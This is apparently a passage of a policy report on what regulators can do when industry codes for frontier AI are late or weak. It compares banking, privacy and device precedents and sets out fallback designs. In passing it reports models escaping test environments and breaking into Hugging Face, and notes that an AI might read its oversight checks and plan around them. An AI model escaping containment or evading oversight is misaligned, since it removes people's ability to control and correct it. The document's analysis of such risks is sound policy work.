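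The new law also helps settle the lawyers' dispute over the general-purpose AI code. Its recitals, which explain the legislators' reasoning, state that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity.

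## How far the precedents apply to frontier AI developers

The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules when the supporting standards were late, but other regulators responded to similar failures with binding rules. The table compares these cases. Times run from the first missed date unless the table gives another starting point.

| Case | What went wrong | Duty already in law | Fallback power | Who wrote the binding rule | Time until the rule applied | Measured result |
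|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device standards | No deadline, and no standards for two decades | Yes | Yes | FDA, for one component | 21 years from the power to the first standard | None |
| US online privacy for adults | Inadequate | No | No | Nobody | – | 20% of busy sites covered all four practices in 2000 |
| EU account fees | Late and inadequate | Partly | No | EU legislators, the EBA and the Commission | 7 years 4 months | None |
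| EU account switching | Poorly followed | No | No | EU legislators | Nearly 7 years from the code's start | Before the law, 19% of test customers succeeded |
| Common euro payments | Slow uptake | No | No | EU legislators, using the banks' design | 3 years 7 months from the proposal | Full changeover in 2014 |
| RFID privacy framework | Inadequate | Yes | No | Nobody, as industry redrafted | 9 months to an endorsed text | None |
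| Do Not Track | Late, then poorly followed | No | No | California's attorney general | 7 years 7 months | None |
| Two Australian online safety codes | Inadequate | No | Yes | eSafety Commissioner | 27 months | None |
| British fraud refunds | Late, then poor results | No | No, until 2023 | Payment Systems Regulator | 6 years | Fraud about 21% lower in the first year |
| British name check | Late | No | Yes | Payment Systems Regulator | 15 months from the end of 2018 | About 99% of transactions covered by 2024 |
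| EU device standards | Late | Yes | Yes | Nobody, as the Commission extended the dates | – | 65 standards cited by June 2026 |
| Seoul safety frameworks | Late or missing | No | No | California's legislature | Under 11 months | 9 of 16 companies published on time |
| EU general-purpose AI code | 69 days late | Yes | Yes | Nobody, as the Commission accepted the code | – | 21 full signatories |
| EU high-risk AI standards | Late | Yes | Yes | Nobody, as the EU postponed the duties | – | 1 standard cited by December 2026 |

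These cases were chosen rather than sampled, and well-documented cases include too many failures because a code that arrives on time and works attracts few inquiries and leaves few documents. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often codes fail or how long a fallback takes on average. They do show what is possible, and a few allow a close comparison. For example, Britain's payments regulator dealt with the same banks over refunds and name checks in the same years, but had the power to impose only the name checks.

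In these cases, binding rules were less common where regulators held a fallback power. Three of the six cases with such a power led to a binding rule, one of which covered only a single component, compared with six of the eight cases without it. Whether firms already had a legal duty seems to matter more. Seven of the eight cases with no such duty ended in a binding rule, but only one of the five with a full duty did. Officials can probably tolerate the lack of a code explaining the duty when firms must behave safely anyway. In two of those five cases, however, an acceptable code arrived within months, so regulators had no need to replace it with a binding rule.

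Regulators saved time when they used a fallback power on a failed code. Britain's name check took 15 months and Australia's standards took 27 months, while most rules that needed new law took three and a half to seven and a half years. California's AI law was much faster, but legislators had started work on it before the Seoul deadline was set.

The precedents suggest that a binding rule quickly follows a missed deadline only if the regulator already has the power to impose one, has a usable text and feels some pressure to act. Frontier developers now have legal duties in the EU and California, so if the same pattern holds for frontier AI, regulators there are more likely to be patient with a late or weak code than to replace it.

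### A few large developers

The small number of developers strengthens the case for a binding rule. Britain's regulator got most of its name check running by ordering six banking groups to adopt it, and a frontier AI regulator would start with about as few companies. Stelling and colleagues have already scored all 12 safety frameworks that companies had published, so a small team could check every major company's paperwork.

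The same feature makes a purely voluntary code more fragile. If one of 300 payment firms has poor controls, most of the damage falls on the people who deal with that firm. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one frontier developer weakens its safety standards, the others face commercial pressure to follow. The paper adds that developers define safety, assess themselves against their own definition and interpret the results, so a rival may not notice the weakening until after a release. Dawson and Segerson's lone volunteer had a reason to keep cutting pollution because a tax was certain to follow if it stopped, but frontier developers have had no equivalent certainty.

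### Counting harm that has not happened

Britain's refund rule is the best-measured fallback in the table because every fraud leaves a payment record. Even so, the figures are hard to interpret. UK Finance put losses from this kind of fraud at £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Some of these cases probably involve payments made before the rule began in October 2024, as some did in 2025, but that explanation gets weaker with time. Fraud may well have grown since the rule's first year.

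Regulators cannot measure a rule's effect on rare catastrophes in this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 82% without the rule (0.98^10) and about 90% with it. Because these chances are so close, a regulator who saw ten years pass without a catastrophe would learn very little about whether the rule had reduced the risk.

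A regulator can instead count warning signs, such as models that escape from a test environment or that firms release without a safety report, but the totals depend on what firms must report. In the United States, reports of medical device problems rose about sevenfold after the FDA required manufacturers to submit them. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack.

Publishing the numbers may not change much either. Since October 2023 Britain's regulator has published figures on how the largest banks handle this fraud. Frontier Economics found that banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but it found limited evidence that publication directly changed how they prevented fraud or refunded victims. Making banks share the cost of refunds had a much clearer effect. This is a reason for concern about the American state laws, which rely heavily on disclosure,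 although they also penalise a company that breaks its own framework.

The comparison is considerably weaker because measurement is difficult. The best evidence that a binding rule worked comes from the case whose harm least resembles an AI catastrophe.

### Who knows enough to write the rule

Regulators turn to industry because they presume that firms know more. Frontier developers do have facts that nobody else has, but a code may not be a good way to obtain them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

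A company with that worry will not bring the same evidence to a drafting meeting with its competitors and hundreds of other participants. A regulator with a legal right to see documents in private might learn more than the people drafting a public code. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers at both organisations significantly uncertain. A developer can therefore know far more than the government and still not know which safeguards are enough.

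Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment that governments currently struggle to provide. Governments also have little settled law to copy. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), existing regulations contain few substantive standards for auditing developers. Companies generally only have to have safety and security policies, and jurisdictions differ on whether those policies must be detailed or meet particular criteria.

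This weakens the comparison with bank refunds, where the regulator could write "half each" and everyone knew what it meant. But officials do not have to invent every requirement. The FDA took its lead-wire rule from an international standard, and the EU built its payments law around schemes that banks already used. A government writing a frontier AI rule in 2023 had very little to draw on. A government writing one now can start from the European code and a dozen published frameworks, so a lack of knowledge is a weaker excuse than it was.

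### Products that can stay out of a market

The banks in these cases could not realistically leave the market. The British regulator saw no evidence that its refund rule had driven firms out, as A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) notes. But a company that offers its model over the internet can delay or block access country by country, and OpenAI already varies its watermarking by region.

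How much this matters depends on who is making the rule. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) argues that Britain lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, but still recommends a flexible, principles-based British regulator for the most advanced AI development. A developer would lose relatively little by staying out of the British market and much more by staying out of the EU's. To escape California's law, it could have to give up far more than the state's customers, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there.

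Withholding a product from a country also leaves some of the risk in place. When the company behind several "nudify" services blocked Australian users, Australians got most of the protection the regulator wanted. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A model that escapes during testing could harm a country that its developer has chosen not to serve, and that country's threat to close its market would do little to prevent the escape.

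*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes other kinds of pressure. Developers would sign a contract accepting outside supervision, and investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make that supervision a condition of doing business with them. The paper acknowledges that a developer told to stop work it had spent years on could withdraw, restructure or move the work somewhere the contract does not reach, so private pressure would mainly bind developers that are willing to be supervised.

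Frontier AI developers can withhold their products from a market, so the precedents apply much less to a medium-sized country acting alone. This limits the EU less, and it least limits the jurisdiction where the developers do their work.

### Governments that fear falling behind

Fear of giving a rival power a strategic advantage has shaped AI policy for years, but it played no part in efforts to improve bank fee documents. Ritchie and colleagues describe a US national security commission that warned in 2021 that the country was unprepared to compete in AI, urged government and industry to win the global race, and recommended caution about regulation. In January 2025 an executive order revoked federal safety requirements that the previous administration had set.

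In the bargaining model, rivalry makes a law less likely, so a company will accept less of a burden to avoid one. Rivalry also lets companies argue that a strict rule at home helps a less careful developer abroad, which Europe's banks could never claim. This argument has some force against a rule that would slow a company down, but much less against a duty to report incidents, which takes staff time without stopping anyone from training a model.

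Competition between governments does not always lead them to weaken their rules. New York and Illinois followed California with similar laws, and each added a stricter requirement. But those states were not competing for military advantage, so their example is weak evidence of how national governments would behave. Rivalry makes the precedents least applicable at national level, where the threat of a binding rule is now least believable.

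### Harm that nobody can refund

Most of the earlier delays were tolerable because much of the damage was repairable. A bank can return stolen money. A customer who paid too much for an account in 2014 may have lost money, but could switch later. Regulators could therefore wait, gather evidence of failure and then legislate.

Once a model has been stolen or its developer has published it for download, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, because anyone who has one can make more. *Who Can Say No?* argues that oversight methods in other fields were developed for risks that were slower, stayed inside one country, could be described in advance and could mostly be undone. It adds that an AI system may be able to read the checks applied to it and plan around them, a problem with no counterpart in banking.

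The electrode wires are the closest precedent for irreversible harm. Children died while the FDA was still relying on warnings and voluntary standards. These were reasonable first steps, but they left some dangerous parts on sale.

When harm from frontier AI can't be reversed, regulators have a stronger reason to keep a fallback rule ready, because a rule that arrives late can't undo the harm. They still have to decide which rule to write, and a bad one can also do damage that is hard to reverse, for instance by holding back a useful medical tool.

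### What a year of drafting costs

Speed deserves a calculation of its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long a skilled person needs, and count a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The growth over any delay is then:

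growth in task length = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

A year contains about 3.3 doublings, which comes to a tenfold increase. Applied to the delays in the earlier cases, the formula gives:

| Delay | Example | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 days | European code for general-purpose AI | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 9 months | RFID framework | 2.5 | nearly 6 times |
| 12 months | Writing Australia's two standards | 3.3 | 10 times |
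| 27 months | The whole Australian process | 7.5 | about 180 times |
| 7 years 4 months | EU account fees | 24 | more than 20 million times |

The absurd figure in the last row shows why nobody should extend the trend over many years. Even the 180-fold figure depends on a steady pace for more than two years, and the pace has not been steady. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A regulator who relied on that rate would have planned for a threefold rise in a year instead of a tenfold one.

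The one-year figure is more reliable, though not exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month estimate, the length of task that models can manage would grow by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year. The length that a particular model can manage is much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift that estimate by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and as of January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

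A tenfold increase in task length means different things at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Test results also overstate how well AI does at real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that forecasters derive from METR's trend with OpenAI's own figures for real work. When models had to succeed 80% of the time, the derived lengths were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

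AI models also improve fastest in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them were useful, although newer models had come closer. A computer can often check whether a cyberattack succeeded, so rules about cyberattacks probably need revising sooner than rules about subtler risks.

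### Two conclusions from the same number

Some people conclude from this speed that governments should prefer codes, because a detailed rule that takes a year to write describes models that developers have already replaced, and amending it takes another year. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) criticises the AI Act for specifying governance processes in detail and for covering both too much and too little. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was written on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that neither is true of agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with outside tools.

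Others draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if capabilities grow tenfold in a year, it is especially risky to go without rules for that year while waiting for a code. They prefer a rough rule now to a refined one later, because the refined one will also be out of date.

Each argument is right about different parts of a rule. A duty to report a model's escape, to let outside evaluators in or to follow a published framework does not go out of date when models improve, but a list of tests or a narrow definition does. California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the Hugging Face hack, which happened about seven months after the definition took effect.

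A code also stays current only if somebody revises it. The Commission expects the European code to be updated at least every two years. At the present rate, two years allows almost seven doublings, or about a hundredfold increase, though this figure should be treated with caution. In September 2026 companies were still working from the text of July 2025. The case for codes therefore depends on quick revision, and a regulator could also revise its own rules quickly if the legislature allowed it.

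Speed is therefore a reason to put the durable duties into binding law early and leave the tests to a document that experts can change within months. The purpose of a fallback is to make sure that this second document appears.

### A default text, drafted before anyone needs it

The regulator could write its own version while the industry or a group of experts is still working on the code. The euro payments law supports this design because legislators had a finished text to build on. The lack of such a text caused much of the delay to the account fee rules. Australia's search companies also revised their code quickly while the regulator was drafting standards for other services.

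A weak default text, however, limits how strict the code can be, because companies will refuse any proposal that would cost them more than the default. They will also lobby over the default itself. Britain's regulator planned to set the limit on scam refunds at £415,000 per claim but cut it to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

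That cut made little difference to most victims, since over 99% of eligible claims fall below the reduced limit. More importantly, officials who lack expertise can still set a strong default. A regulator could combine the best practices that Stelling and colleagues found in published frameworks, which would ask for more than any single company does.

The Commission could begin such a draft now. Article 56 can be read as letting it replace a code that no longer works, and having a text ready would make it much more believable that the Commission would use that power.

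### A start that needs no decision

Under an automatic start, the default takes effect on a fixed date unless an approved code is in place. No official has to decide whether to confront the industry, so nobody can lobby over that decision. The EU's duties on general-purpose models came close to this design. They had a fixed start date with or without a code, and the drafters finished the code in time. EU legislators also chose fixed dates for high-risk AI rather than making the duties wait for the supporting texts.

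A crude default could displace a good code that needs only a few more weeks. Legislators can deal with this risk by leaving a gap between the code's deadline and the date the default automatically takes effect, like the three months in Article 56.

A harder problem is that a legislature can postpone its own automatic date, as the EU did for high-risk AI and for old payment formats. No design can prevent that. But the high-risk postponement needed votes in both the European Parliament and the Council, and it came into force only just before the original date. With an automatic start, people who want more time have to ask for it in public and win a vote, whereas an agency with a discretionary power can cause the same delay by doing nothing.

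Automatic rules suit duties that companies can clearly carry out, so they suit publishing a safety framework or reporting an escape better than proving that hiring software is fair.

### Orders to named companies

A regulator can order particular companies to act instead of writing a rule for the whole sector. Britain did this with the name check, and the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are a milder version. An order can also be tailored to a company's circumstances. For example, the regulator could require a company whose sandbox failed to show that it has fixed it, without making every other developer fill in the same forms.

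Orders that name specific companies don't cover those just below the threshold. In Britain, smaller firms took years to adopt the name check. At the current pace of AI development, a developer just below the threshold could overtake a named company within months. Choosing companies individually also lets a government favour its friends or punish its critics.

Published criteria would resolve much of this. The regulator could name every company above a set level of computing power or measured ability, review the list several times a year, and give reasons for each order so that a court can examine them. For smaller developers, *Who Can Say No?* suggests rules proportionate to a model's capability and supervisory services that several companies share. None of these measures would work against a developer abroad that ignores the order, which is a problem for every design here.

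### Interim rules that end when the code begins

A temporary rule could apply from the day the code is due and lapse once the regulator approves a code. None of the earlier cases had exactly this arrangement. The closest is the European code, which legislators intended as a stopgap until a formal standard exists.

An interim rule is attractive because it can remove the financial benefit of delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that complying with a code would cost a company 30 a year. With no interim rule, each month of delay saves the company 2.5. If the interim rule costs 40 a year, each month of delay costs it about 0.8 more than the code would, which gives it a reason to hurry. But if the interim rule costs only 12 a year, the company still saves 1.5 for each month of delay.

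| Interim rule's yearly cost | Effect on the company of each month without a code costing 30 a year |
|---|---|
| No interim rule | saves 2.5 |
| 12 | saves 1.5 |
| 40 | loses about 0.8 |

Companies can fairly object to paying for one set of procedures and then replacing them, as banks did when they ran two payment systems at once. The best answer is to limit the interim rule to things that any code will require, so that no work is wasted. But a rule that modest is also likely to be cheap to follow, so it would reduce the reward for delay without removing it. Adding a duty that companies dislike but can easily drop later, such as monthly reports to the regulator, might reduce that reward further.

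Promising that the rule will lapse once a code is approved also gives industry a reason to write a weak code just to end the rule. The body that approves the code should therefore be separate from the one that organises the drafting, unlike in the EU, where the AI Office did both.

### Extensions with a reason and a limit

Some extensions are sensible, and a regulator that cannot grant one may approve a bad text on time. Britain's exemptions from the name check and the EU's extra months for old payment formats both came with a new deadline, and both projects succeeded. The FTC set no new date when it gave websites more time, and it later dropped its demand for a law.

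An official who wants to grant an extension can nearly always find a reason, so requiring one in writing may produce only boilerplate. The deadline may also have been unrealistic from the start, like the ten weeks in the Commission's revised request for high-risk AI standards. In that case, a strict rule would have punished the drafters for the Commission's mistake.

Reasons given for a delay are more useful when outsiders can check them. The regulator could publish the unfinished draft with a list of open disputes, so that anyone can see whether the remaining work is technical or one side is refusing to agree. It could also grant an extension only for causes outside the control of those who gain from the delay, allow only one extension, and cap its length. At the current rate, the length of task that AI can complete would still grow by nearly 80% during a three-month extension.
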